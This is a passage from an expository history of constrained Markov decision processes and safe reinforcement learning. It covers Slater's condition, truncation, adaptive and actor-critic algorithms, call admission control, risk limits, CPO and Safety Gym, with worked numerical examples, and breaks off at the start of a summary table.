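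Many arguments about constrained problems rely on *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to satisfy every limit with room to spare. This keeps the prices finite. Let C* be the optimal cost and suppose that a policy u stays below every limit by at least δ. If there is no duality gap and λ is an optimal set of prices, then C* is the smallest value of the Lagrangian at those prices, and so

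C* ≤ C(u) + Σ λ_k (D_k(u) − V_k) ≤ C(u) − δ Σ λ_k.

Rearranging gives

Σ λ_k ≤ (C(u) − C*)/δ.

For the machine, always repairing costs 1.67 and keeps the worn share at 0.167, which is 0.133 below the limit. An engineer who knows only that costs can't be negative can conclude that the price is at most 1.67/0.133 = 12.5 and search between 0 and 12.5. The exact price is 2. As the allowance δ shrinks to zero, the bound goes to infinity, as in the earlier example where the limit was the lowest attainable value.

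The spare room also protects the solution against errors in the model. If the machine wears out with probability 0.21 instead of 0.2, the cost of meeting the 30% limit rises from 1.40 to 1.47. With a limit of exactly one sixth, the operator must repair every time, and the same small error leaves no feasible policy, because the lowest attainable worn share becomes 17.4%. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993), in *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, establish conditions under which small changes in the costs, transition probabilities or discount factor have only small effects on the optimal value and control, and also study singular problems. The last part of the monograph opens with a chapter on this kind of sensitivity.

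It then examines what happens as the discount factor approaches 1. In the machine example, the discounted cost of meeting the 30% limit depends on the initial state, but the dependence fades:

| β | Machine starts good | Machine starts worn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 2.18 |
| 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.47 |
| 0.999 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

Both columns approach the long-run average of 1.40. A further chapter shows the same convergence for a problem over a fixed number of steps as that number grows. The average-cost solution is simpler because it doesn't depend on the starting state, and engineers can use these results to judge when it is a good substitute for the solution to a problem with an actual discount factor or deadline.

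### Back to a finite program

A computer cannot solve a linear program with infinitely many unknowns by listing them, so the book's final chapter deals with *truncation*, which replaces the infinite set of states with a finite one. For the router, the natural method is to assume that the buffer holds at most N packets. With N = 20, two power levels and the option to refuse packets, the program has 80 unknowns, and the simplex method can solve it easily.

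With constant low power and no refusals, an unlimited buffer holds 2.10 packets on average. The truncated model gives 1.10 for N = 3, 1.99 for N = 10 and 2.10 for N = 20, to two decimal places. The error shrinks quickly as N grows because long queues are rare.

A limit makes truncation riskier, however. Suppose the mean number of packets waiting may not exceed 2.0. In the model with N = 10, constant low power gives a mean of 1.99, so an engineer who wanted to save power would choose it. With the unlimited buffer, the same policy breaks the limit. The truncated model underestimates the mean because it drops the packets that would have made the queue longest.

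The engineer could solve the truncated problem with a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.9, to leave a margin for the error. Some policy must meet the stricter limit, so this again requires Slater's condition. Most earlier methods of approximating constrained problems used the contracting framework, and Altman notes in his 1998 article that his approach does not need a Slater-type condition. One way to avoid the condition is to truncate the model so that it can only underestimate costs. The optimal cost in the finite model is then a lower bound on the true optimal cost and, under suitable assumptions, rises to it as N grows. The value is correct in the limit even if the policy computed for a particular N slightly exceeds the constraint.

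Altman gives three truncation schemes for total cost and treats average cost separately. A later paper, *Finite-state approximations to discounted and average cost constrained Markov decision processes*, proves that under discounting, the optimal value of the finite model converges to that of the original. Its method for computing nearly optimal policies also requires the transition probabilities to vary continuously.

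The chapter's last section also uses truncation to help count randomisations in infinite models. In a finite unichain model with K constraints, the bound is K extra actions, regardless of buffer size. If the policies for increasingly large buffers converge, the limiting policy also needs at most K extra actions.

### What the theory takes as given

In their 1991 article, Altman and Shwartz define the constrained problem for given constants V₁, …, V_K, and allow the costs to be any real-valued functions of state and action for which the averages make sense. The monograph's theorems concern whether an optimal policy exists, what form it takes, and how to compute or approximate it. The monograph has no chapter on how to choose the constants or the costs.

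Sensitivity analysis comes closest to examining the inputs. It can show, for example, that a 1% error in the assumed cost of a delayed packet will hardly change the optimal policy, but the engineer has to suspect the error first. If the cost measures the wrong thing, such as delay when users care about dropped calls, the error has no obvious size.

For the book's main applications, this was a sensible division of labour. Standards and contracts already specified a network's costs and limits, and if a delay limit was too loose, customers would complain and the operator could tighten it. Engineers could specify what they wanted, but they still had to work out how to achieve it with several kinds of traffic on one link. When a model put a limit on a substitute for the real concern, as de Waal's did with the mean time of calls, an engineer could see what the substitute left out and measure it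 if necessary.

The theory is also general because it assumes little about the costs. The proofs rely on costs being numbers attached to states and actions, adding up over time, and not growing too fast. A dropped packet and an injury can both meet these conditions once somebody has assigned them numbers. If the worn machine were a bus with worn brakes, and the repair cost and 30% limit stayed the same, the linear program would still give a policy of repairing the brakes with probability 7/15 and otherwise sending the bus out.

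## The first learning algorithms with constraints

The repair probability of 7/15 depends on knowing that a good machine wears out with probability 0.2 per period. An operator without that figure has to estimate it while running the machine. Altman and Shwartz addressed this problem in *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains* (1991), eight years before the monograph appeared. The paper gives two explicit policies for a finite system with unknown transition probabilities and limits on several long-run average costs. A companion article, *Adaptive control of constrained Markov chains: Criteria and policies* (1991), shows that a controller can achieve the same optimal cost as when the probabilities are known in advance, without requiring a prior distribution over them.

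### Estimating the probabilities

The operator of the repair machine could estimate the probability that a good machine becomes worn by counting how often it happens. If 210 of the first 1,000 good periods end with the machine worn, the estimate is 0.21, and the linear program gives a repair probability of 0.49 instead of the correct 7/15 (about 0.467). The operator uses 0.49 for a while, updates the count and solves the program again. As the estimate approaches the true value of 0.2, the repair probability approaches 7/15. The early errors don't affect the long-run average, so even a machine that is worn for its first 10,000 periods meets the 30% limit if the operator gets the policy right afterwards.

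The estimates improve only for actions that the controller keeps trying. If the first three repairs happen to fail, an operator who trusts the count will conclude that repairs never work, stop repairing, and never discover the mistake. One remedy is to keep testing every action, but less and less often. Tests in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on continue forever, but they take up only 0.1% of the first million periods.

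In *Time-Sharing Policies for Controlled Markov-Chains* (1993), Altman and Shwartz recommend time sharing partly because it suits adaptive problems. The server with two classes of jobs doesn't need the arrival rates. It can record the average number of class 2 jobs under each priority order and adjust how often it uses each. If the averages are 2.0 jobs when class 2 comes last and 0.7 when it comes first, class 2 must have priority in (2.0 − 1.2)/(2.0 − 0.7), or about 62%, of the busy cycles to meet a limit of 1.2.

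### Ranking survival above theft

Reinforcement learning can work without estimating transition probabilities. *Q-learning*, a standard method, stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The program updates this estimate each time it takes that action in that state, based on the reward it receives and the state that follows.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to several criteria. Their example is Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other, so it stays put and starves. As a compromise, they propose minimising thefts subject to the ass eating enough to stay alive.

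Their learner keeps two estimates for each state and action, one for food and one for thefts. It compares actions by food first, ignoring any food beyond the amount needed for survival, and uses thefts only to break ties. When it updates the theft estimate, it therefore looks ahead only to actions that are best for food. If it looked ahead to the action with the fewest thefts, the estimate would describe a future in which the ass guards both plates and dies.

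Ignoring surplus food at every step can make the learner underestimate how much a policy provides. Suppose the ass needs 10 units, and a policy gives it an equal chance of eating 20 or 4. The expected amount is 12, which is enough, but a learner that cuts the 20 to 10 before averaging gets 7 and rejects the policy. Because the learner never overestimates, it never accepts a policy that provides too little, though it may miss the best policy that provides enough. A revision note from 2004 thanks Peter Geibel, whose work on risk is discussed below, for finding a problem in how the original version converted the constrained problem into an unconstrained one.

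Gábor and colleagues ran their experiments on tic-tac-toe, ranking the result of the game above finishing quickly. Against opponents of varying skill, the learner with two criteria avoided defeat in 85% to 100% of the final positions it could reach, compared with 73% to 76% for a learner that used only the result. The advantage came mostly from exploration, because the second criterion led the learner to try new moves. When they made the simpler learner explore deliberately, it did about as well. The experiments tested the ranking of criteria but not a numerical limit like the one on food.

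### Admitting calls to a shared link

*Reinforcement Learning for Call Admission Control and Routing under Quality of Service* (Tong and Brown, 2002) brought a real network problem with constraints to the journal *Machine Learning*. It extends *Optimizing Admission Control while Ensuring Quality of Service in Multimedia Networks* (Brown, Tong and Singh, 1998). Calls arrive at random at a link with a fixed bandwidth of 1. The controller accepts or rejects each call, and the network receives a fixed payment for each one accepted. The aim is to maximize revenue while meeting the service contracts.

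A call alternates between sending at a constant rate and sending nothing. The main experiment has two types:

| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth while sending | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Share of time spent sending | 25% | 10% |
| Calls arriving per unit of time | 0.067 | 0.2 |
| Mean length of a call | 60 | 60 |
| Payment per call | 5 | 1 |

Both types of call use 0.02 of the link on average, but type II calls send in rarer, heavier bursts. The safest rule reserves the full sending rate for every call, so it accepts at most five type II calls, which together would use only a tenth of the link on average. Accepting more is usually harmless because the calls rarely all send at once.

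The *capacity constraint* sets the acceptable risk of congestion. In the experiment, the calls' total demand may exceed the link's bandwidth at most 0.1% of the time. For a link carrying only type II calls, the table's figures imply congestion 0.09% of the time with 13 calls and 0.15% with 14, so the limit allows 13 calls instead of five.

A linear program could in principle find the best admission policy. Tong and Brown give three reasons for learning it instead. The arrival rates may depend on how many calls are already in progress, a policy computed from one model may do badly when traffic changes, and even a network with four nodes, twelve links and three types of call has more than 10⁴⁵ states.

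Their controller uses Q-learning, adapted to the varying time between calls. The state is the number of calls of each type in progress, together with the type of the new call. Suppose the controller takes action a in state s and earns r, and the next call arrives t units of time later, in state s′. The update is

new Q(s, a) = (1 − g) · Q(s, a) + g · [r + e^(−αt) · max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum is over the actions b permitted in s′, g is the step size and α is a small discount rate. The experiments used g = 0.01 and α = 0.0001. If Q(s, accept) is 100, the call pays 5, and the best value when the next call arrives four units later is 98, the bracket comes to 102.96 and the new estimate is 100.03. After many such steps, the controller accepts a call if Q(s, accept) exceeds Q(s, reject). A call that pays 1 may fail this test even when there is room, because it could take the place of a later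 call that pays 5.

Some combinations of calls occur so rarely that the controller would otherwise learn little about them. In one calculation with the experiment's traffic, the most common combination occurs 23% of the time and the rarest about 0.0001%. During training, the controller therefore steers towards the combinations it has visited least. Tong and Brown suggest doing this offline with recorded traffic, and exploring much less once the controller manages a live link.

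### Two ways to apply the capacity limit

The stricter way to apply the limit is to forbid every combination of calls that would exceed it if the link stayed in that combination forever. The controller must reject any call that would produce one. This is easy to enforce because the number of calls rises only when the controller accepts one, and a departing call can only reduce congestion. Tong and Brown point out that such a ban may be impossible in other systems, where chance can lead to a forbidden state whatever the controller does.

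The looser rule, which they take from Mitra, Reiman and Wang, limits the average congestion over all the combinations that the link passes through. Suppose a link spends 90% of its time in states with 0.05% congestion and 10% in states with 0.4%. The average is 0.085%, which the looser rule allows, although the stricter rule forbids the states with 0.4%. Only the looser rule has the form of an ordinary CMDP constraint. It is harder to apply because the share of time spent in each state depends on the policy, and the policy depends on which states are allowed.

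Tong and Brown turned the looser rule back into a ban on individual states. They started with a very permissive cutoff for each combination of calls and lowered it until the measured average fell just below 0.1%, which gave a cutoff of 0.39%. For type II calls alone, this cutoff would raise the maximum from 13 to 16. With 16 calls in progress, the link would be congested 0.33% of the time, more than three times the target, so the extra capacity would mean worse service for customers who call at busy times.

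The controller can also learn which combinations to ban. It bans a combination if it has seen congestion in more than 10% of over 200 visits, in more than 1% of over 2,000 visits, or in more than 0.1% of over 20,000 visits. In the last case, it must record more than twenty congested visits before it bans the combination. These visits are acceptable when each one results in a few lost packets, especially if the controller trains on recorded traffic.

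Under the stricter rule, learning increased revenue by about 25% over accepting every call that the capacity limit allowed. Letting calls share bandwidth, instead of reserving the full rate for each, added about 15%. Together, the two changes brought in about 45% more than the simplest policy. A controller that learned the congestion figures as it ran reached the same policy as one given them in advance. Revenue was higher still under the looser capacity rule.

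### A limit on unequal treatment

The controller earned the extra revenue by rejecting many more of the calls that paid less. Tong and Brown therefore added a *fairness constraint*, under which the rejection rates of the two types may differ by at most five percentage points on average. Fairness depends on past decisions as well as on the calls in progress, so a ban on individual combinations of calls can't enforce it. Tong and Brown added the history of requests and rejections to the state. This made the number of states infinite, so they rounded the difference in rejection rates to one of 100 levels.

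Tong and Brown used Beutler and Ross's method of multipliers for this constraint. The controller maximises revenue minus ω times the gap in rejection rates, and a binary search gave ω = 80. An exact solution might need to randomise in one state, but they used only non-randomised policies because, with so many states, the loss from not randomising in one of them is tiny.

For this test they changed the payments to 1 for type I and 10 for type II. Learning outperformed a simple fair policy by less than before, because the constraint forces any policy to accept more of the less valuable calls.

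Another experiment combined admission with routing through the network of four nodes and twelve links. Each link kept its own estimates. For every possible route, the controller added up the gain from carrying the call on each link, compared with rejecting it, and picked the route with the largest total. It rejected the call if no total was positive. The learned policy earned almost 40% more than a common rule that tries the direct route first. It used the longer routes only for a small portion of the most valuable calls, which paid eight times as much as the others. The capacity limit in this experiment was the simple one that reserves the full sending rate for every call.

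### Updating the policy and the price together

A search over ω is slow if the controller has to learn a new policy for every value it tries. The algorithm in Borkar's *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (2005) updates the multiplier while the controller is still learning the policy. In an *actor-critic* method, the actor is the policy, stored as adjustable probabilities, and the critic is a set of estimates of the costs that follow from each state. The constrained version adds the multiplier as a third quantity.

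For the repair machine, the updates after each period could work as follows:

1. The critic compares the latest charge, 10 for a repair plus λ for a worn period, with its estimates. If the charge and the estimated cost from the next state exceed what the critic expected, it raises its estimate for the state the period began in.
2. The actor makes repair slightly more likely if the critic's estimates show that repairing a worn machine is cheaper than continuing to run it, and slightly less likely if they show the opposite.
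3. The multiplier rises by 0.7 steps after a worn period and falls by 0.3 steps after a good one, but never below zero. These changes cancel out when the machine is worn 30% of the time, which is the limit.

None of the updates uses the wear probability of 0.2. Their step sizes shrink at different rates. After n periods, for example, they could be n^(−0.6) for the critic, n^(−0.8) for the actor and 1/n for the multiplier. By the millionth period, the critic's step would be about 16 times the actor's, and the actor's about 16 times the multiplier's. *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) uses the same ordering, with the critic fastest and the multiplier slowest.

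The separation lets each update treat the slower quantities as fixed. The critic takes many periods to estimate a policy's cost, and if the policy changed just as quickly, the estimates would describe a mixture of old policies. Similarly, while λ hardly moves, the actor is solving an ordinary MDP with one cost and can get close to the best policy for that λ before λ changes.

This also makes the multiplier simple to update. The best policy changes with the multiplier, but the *envelope theorem* of mathematical economics, which Borkar uses in his analysis, means the controller doesn't need to forecast that change. At the best policy for a given multiplier, a small adjustment of the policy has almost no effect on the Lagrangian. The Lagrangian's rate of change with respect to the multiplier is therefore the amount by which the constrained cost exceeds its limit, which the controller can observe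 directly.

If the repair policy adjusted immediately to the price λ, the operator would never repair while λ was below 2, and λ would rise by 0.7 steps per period. Above 2, the operator would always repair, and λ would fall by 0.13 steps per period on average. λ would settle around 2, the correct value, but the policy would keep switching between "never repair" in about 16% of periods and "always repair" in 84%. The machine would be worn 30% of the time overall, although neither policy alone is optimal.

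Later methods handled large problems by replacing tables of estimates with formulas that have fewer adjustable parameters. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation for discounted cost constrained Markov decision processes*, presents the first such actor-critic method for several limits. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that their version for long-run averages converges, but only to a locally optimal policy. Their test case was still a networking problem, routing through a network of queues with limits on the average queue lengths. *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) still uses different speeds in its constrained method, where the actor moves faster than the critic and the multiplier has its own step size.

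### The probability of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, limit the *risk* of a policy, which is the probability that the system ever enters an *error state*, a state that is undesirable or dangerous to enter. The user sets a threshold that the risk must not exceed. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, an earlier version of the work, calls error states "fatal states".

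To fit this into a CMDP, the controller records a cost of 1 when the system enters an error state and 0 otherwise. The run ends at the first error, so the total is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of an error. With discounting, the expected total would no longer equal that probability. If a plant has a 0.1% chance of an accident at each step, the probability of an accident within 1,000 steps is 63%, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the expected total is only 9%, because accidents late in the run add little to it.

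Geibel and Wysotzki therefore leave the risk undiscounted even when they discount the ordinary reward. This creates another problem, because the linear program uses one set of shares of time for every criterion, and two criteria that weight time differently no longer have a common set.

They use the example of a chemical plant to argue for keeping risk separate from reward. The plant's output has a market price, but an explosion that injures people has no agreed price. Setting a separate limit on the probability of an explosion avoids the need for one, although the user still has to decide what probability is acceptable.

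Their learning algorithm scores each action by ξ times its expected reward minus its risk. It begins with ξ = 0, where only risk counts, and raises ξ as long as the learned policy stays within the threshold. A constructed example with four ways of running a plant shows how this works:

| Operation | Reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0.2% |
| Steady | 65 | 0.5% |
| Brisk | 80 | 0.8% |
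| Fast | 90 | 3.0% |

The cautious policy has the highest score until ξ reaches 0.0003. The brisk policy then has the highest score until ξ reaches 0.0022, and the fast policy does after that. With a threshold of 1%, the algorithm stops at the brisk policy, which is the right choice. With a threshold of 0.6%, it stops at the cautious policy. The steady policy is also permitted and earns more, but no value of ξ gives it the highest score. Geibel and Wysotzki describe the algorithm as a heuristic for finding good non-randomised policies, and it does not guarantee the best one.

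Geibel and Wysotzki applied their algorithm to a feed tank upstream of a distillation column. The inflow to the tank varies at random, and the controller sets the outflow. The aim is to keep the outflow close to the rate at which the column works best while keeping the tank within its permitted range. Chemical engineers had already formulated this as a control problem with limits on the probability of violating the bounds, and had solved it under restrictive assumptions about the system. Geibel and Wysotzki report that their algorithm controlled the tank successfully and can also be used when some of those assumptions do not hold.

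### From congestion to accidents

The mathematics changed little when the constraint limited danger. Derman had already bounded the probability of failure in 1963, and a cost of 1 for entering an error state is as easy to add up as a cost of 1 for a dropped packet. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) group Geibel and Wysotzki's work with methods that change what the learner optimises rather than how it explores.

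The difference matters most during exploration. Tong and Brown's controller learns that a combination of calls is unacceptable by letting that combination congest the link. To estimate a 1% risk to within about a tenth of its value, a learner needs around 100 accidents, or 10,000 runs. For a chemical plant, those runs have to be simulated, so somebody must build a model of the plant after all, and the learned risk is only as accurate as that model. The learner still has an advantage over the linear program, because a simulator can produce sample runs without listing every transition probability.

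A ban like Tong and Brown's is also harder to apply to a tank, because an admission controller can always refuse the next call but a tank's operator can't refuse a sudden inflow. If every policy carries some risk, the limit on risk has to be above zero. A network averages its losses over millions of packets, but a single plant either has the accident or doesn't, so a 1% limit applies across many possible runs, only one of which will take place.

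The early learning papers drew on Altman's articles more than on his monograph. Gábor and colleagues cite Altman and Shwartz's 1991 work among studies of constrained problems. Tong and Brown cite both that work and Gábor and colleagues, but take their method for the fairness limit from Beutler and Ross. They do not cite the monograph, which came out in 1999; they had first submitted their article in March of that year. Geibel and Wysotzki mention the book in a remark about work by Dolgov and Durfee, not as the source of their definition of risk. Geibel's first algorithm is more closely connected to the earlier theory, since it compares policies by an abstract ordering of several criteria, much as Gábor and colleagues had done for the ass and its two plates.

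## How safety came to be stated as a cost budget

By 2017, reinforcement learning could train *neural networks*, formulas with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, to control simulated robots. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) added limits to this kind of training in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They give the example of a robot arm that learns by trial and error to assemble a product in a factory and could damage itself, the plant or people nearby. To keep such a robot safe, they use a CMDP that limits expected discounted costs.

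Methods that adjust a multiplier while the policy is still changing, such as Borkar's, guarantee a policy within the limits only once learning has finished, so a robot arm could still hit someone while it is learning. Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to stay within the limits too.

### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Their method, CPO, improves a policy in many small steps. In each round the program runs its current policy π_k, records the rewards and costs, and picks a new policy π. It has to predict the cost of π from data gathered under π_k.

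An exact formula for the difference exists. Let the *advantage* A_C(s, a) be the change in expected future cost if the controller takes action a in state s once, instead of following the old policy there. Then

J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where J_C is the expected discounted total cost, and the average E is over the new policy's actions in the states that the new policy would visit. The program can't evaluate this, because it has never run the new policy and does not know how often it would visit each state. CPO therefore uses the old policy's state frequencies as a substitute. The resulting approximation is called a *surrogate*, and the next policy is the solution of this problem:

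maximise E[A(s, a)], subject to

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d for each cost C with limit d,

mean KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ.

A is the advantage for the reward. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The last condition confines the new policy to a *trust region* around the old one, where the old state frequencies are still roughly right.

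The repair machine shows what can go wrong without a trust region. Suppose the discount factor is β = 0.9, the machine starts out good, and the discounted share of worn time is limited to 30%. The current policy repairs a worn machine with probability 0.5, which gives a worn share of 24.7%, and the operator wants to save money by repairing less. According to the surrogate, lowering the repair probability to 0.324 would bring the worn share to exactly 30%. But a machine that is repaired less is worn more often, which creates more chances to skip a repair, so the true share is 31.5%. With a trust region of δ = 0.01, as Achiam and colleagues used, the first step can lower the probability only to 0.359, where the true share is 29.9%. The second step lowers it to 0.356, where the true share is 30%.

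Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far such a step can overshoot:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from using the new policy for one step. The bound is very loose. With their settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the factor in front of ε is about 5,600. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total above 200, so with a limit of 10 the bound excludes nothing once ε exceeds 0.034. They also derive an update that would respect the limits exactly by penalizing every departure from the old policy, but its steps are too small to be practical when γ is close to 1.

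The program they ran departs from the theory in further ways. It treats the reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If a bad step has already broken the limit and no nearby policy would satisfy it, the program takes a recovery step chosen only to reduce the cost. For extra margin, they usually add to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. Whether CPO stays near its limits therefore has to be tested by experiment.

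### Circles, apples and bombs

In the first of two simulated tasks, called Circle, the robot earns a reward for running around a large circle, 10 or 15 units in radius. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a straight band only 5 or 6 units wide. The band has no walls, and leaving it affects only the cost. In the second task, Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The robots are a sliding point, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a simple humanoid.

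The limit is 10 for the ant and the humanoid in Circle. It is 0.1 per 15-step episode for the point in Gather, or about one bomb in every ten episodes.

In all the experiments, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there. The comparison method, which updated a multiplier gradually, usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but its cost often went too high or too low during training. In one run of Circle, the ant's cost was acceptable until about the 350th round, when the ant learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations for the point robot but could greatly reduce its reward. CPO avoids the lag because it recalculates its multipliers from scratch at each step.

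Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant ran around the circle and accumulated enormous costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn reward.

### An argument from safety engineering

Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for *safe exploration*, which means learning by trial and error without dangerous trials. They start from systems safety, the engineering discipline behind rules such as NASA's, in which making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. They regard constraints as the natural way to express this.

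They have two objections to putting safety into a single reward. First, designers can't work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training, and the ant in Circle shows how narrow the useful range can be. Second, a penalty that eventually yields a safe policy does nothing to keep the system safe during training. The second objection also applies to the CMDP. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't by itself keep the system within them while it learns; the algorithm has to do that.

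They prefer a limit to several competing objectives because, they argue, safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for the distance between a robot and a wall, but less so for collisions with people, where the saturation point would seem to be zero. Even among agents that meet the limit with the same return, their own ranking rules favor the one with the lower average cost over training.

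Ray and colleagues also address the objection that constraints don't solve the problem of misstated rewards, because a designer can misstate a cost just as easily. They reply that programs can learn costs from human data by the same techniques as rewards. They also conjecture that a separate cost would transfer better to new tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people still applies when the product being assembled changes, even though the old reward is useless. They tested neither idea in these experiments.

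### A budget of 25

Ray and colleagues built OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments intended to compare algorithms and measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they are training. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a cluttered space. The clutter can include hazards (circles on the floor that it must not enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins.

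The simulator knows the position of every object, so it can compute the cost with a simple test. The cost for a step is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard or touching a gremlin, and 0 otherwise. Hazards have no physical effect on the robot. The designer also chooses which events incur a cost. For example, the robot can knock over a vase in both versions of the goal task, but this incurs a cost only in the harder one.

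In the experiments, every unsafe step counts as 1 whatever the cause, and the expected total may not exceed 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A robot could reach this limit by taking 25 steps to cross one hazard or by striking 25 separate objects. The limit is the same for all three robots, all three tasks and both difficulty levels, so it serves as a common standard for comparison rather than an estimate of what anyone would tolerate in a particular setting. A network's delay limit for voice, by contrast, came from what callers could tolerate. Ray and colleagues call the threshold a "human-selected hyperparameter", which the designer sets before training, and the software leaves the choice to the user.

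Ray and colleagues trained each point and car robot for ten million steps. A run whose average matched the budget exactly would include 250,000 unsafe steps. In its announcement, OpenAI envisions a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them, but Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods like those they tested must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

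The comparison covered five algorithms on 18 environments, with three runs each. PPO and TRPO are widely used learning methods that ignore the costs. The versions "with multiplier" add a penalty that adapts during training. All figures are relative to PPO, and excess cost means cost above 25 per episode.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
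| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, whereas the gradual multipliers it was supposed to improve on removed nearly all of it, reversing the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder than the old ones. They also left out the learned prediction of unsafe states that served as a safety margin in 2017, and they tuned each class of algorithm by hand, so the comparison does not settle which approach is best. It does show that a proof about an idealised update is little help in predicting how a neural network will behave.

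The algorithms that kept close to the limit also lost two thirds or more of the return. For the four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier had a normalised return of 0.0. Under the ranking rules, any agent that meets the limit ranks above any agent that breaks it, so a robot that stays within the limit but achieves nothing ranks above a useful one that slightly exceeds it.

### Stating a limit and finding a weight

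The best experimental evidence that limits are easier to state than penalties comes from video games. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues wanted to specify how game characters behave without repeatedly adjusting the reward. Their character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

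The first attempt used penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. When the only requirement was to look at the marker, all seven weights produced a character that looked at it often enough, and many of those characters also reached the goal efficiently. When the lava requirement was added, two of the 49 combinations of weights gave good results. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

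Roy and colleagues then replaced the weights with limits. Each cost is 1 when the character is doing a certain thing and 0 when it is not, so the average cost is the share of time spent doing it. "Stay out of lava 99% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01, and the designer has nothing to convert. If the cost is arbitrary, a limit on it can be as hard to interpret as a weight. They mention an earlier project whose researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to find out what range of costs would make sensible limits.

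Setting limits still left some work to do. When Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements at once, the character met all of them but never learned to reach its goal. To fix this, they had to require success in 99% of episodes and use that requirement's multiplier to strengthen the reward. In another test, they required that the character never touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier grew without bound and ruined the training until they rescaled the multipliers so that their sum could not exceed 1.

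The 343 failures also need careful interpretation because a grid with seven values per weight is coarse. A multiplier method also searches over weights, but it adjusts them during training instead of starting again for each guess. The experiment therefore supports two separate claims. An adaptive search found good behaviour where a fixed grid had failed, and a designer could describe that behaviour directly as a set of frequencies. The second claim describes the advantage of the CMDP as a language. Neither claim is specific to safety, since looking at a marker is harmless.

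Szepesvári, who had worked with Gábor and Kalmár on learning with several criteria in 1998, discusses Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis holds that every goal can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári thinks that using several objectives is more often the easiest way to specify a real problem. For example, a government facing an epidemic wants to limit infections and protect the economy, and self-driving car software has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

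Even with the right multipliers, merging these objectives into one reward is not enough, because many policies then tie for the highest merged reward and some of them break the limits, as with the repair machine at a price of 2. Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy earns Alice the same, but if she always plays rock, Bob can change his strategy and beat her. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. A reward that depends only on state and action, and does not change over time, cannot express these problems. Sutton's hypothesis may still hold under suitable conditions on what counts as a goal, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to state those conditions in full.

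Szepesvári also simulated the usual type of algorithm, which updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, as Borkar's does. In a problem with one state and two actions, the policy kept swinging between extremes, as the repair policy did when it adjusted immediately to the price. A designer who stops training at an arbitrary point could therefore end up with an extreme policy, even if the average over training looks right. With the speeds reversed, the policy settled near the right mixture, though slowly.

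Some people are also unwilling to let a system choose at random. Szepesvári notes that randomised decisions by a website or a self-driving car raise questions of accountability. But checking whether a non-randomised policy can meet a set of limits is NP-hard, while the same check with randomisation is a linear program. To see why, suppose that the states are N towns, the actions are roads, and leaving the home town earns 1. Without randomisation, a driver who starts at home can earn exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) in discounted reward only by returning every N steps, on a tour that visits every town once. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard.

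### What came from the book

All four of these discussions of constraints refer to Altman's monograph, but they use it to different degrees.

| Work | Taken from Altman | Main tools from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
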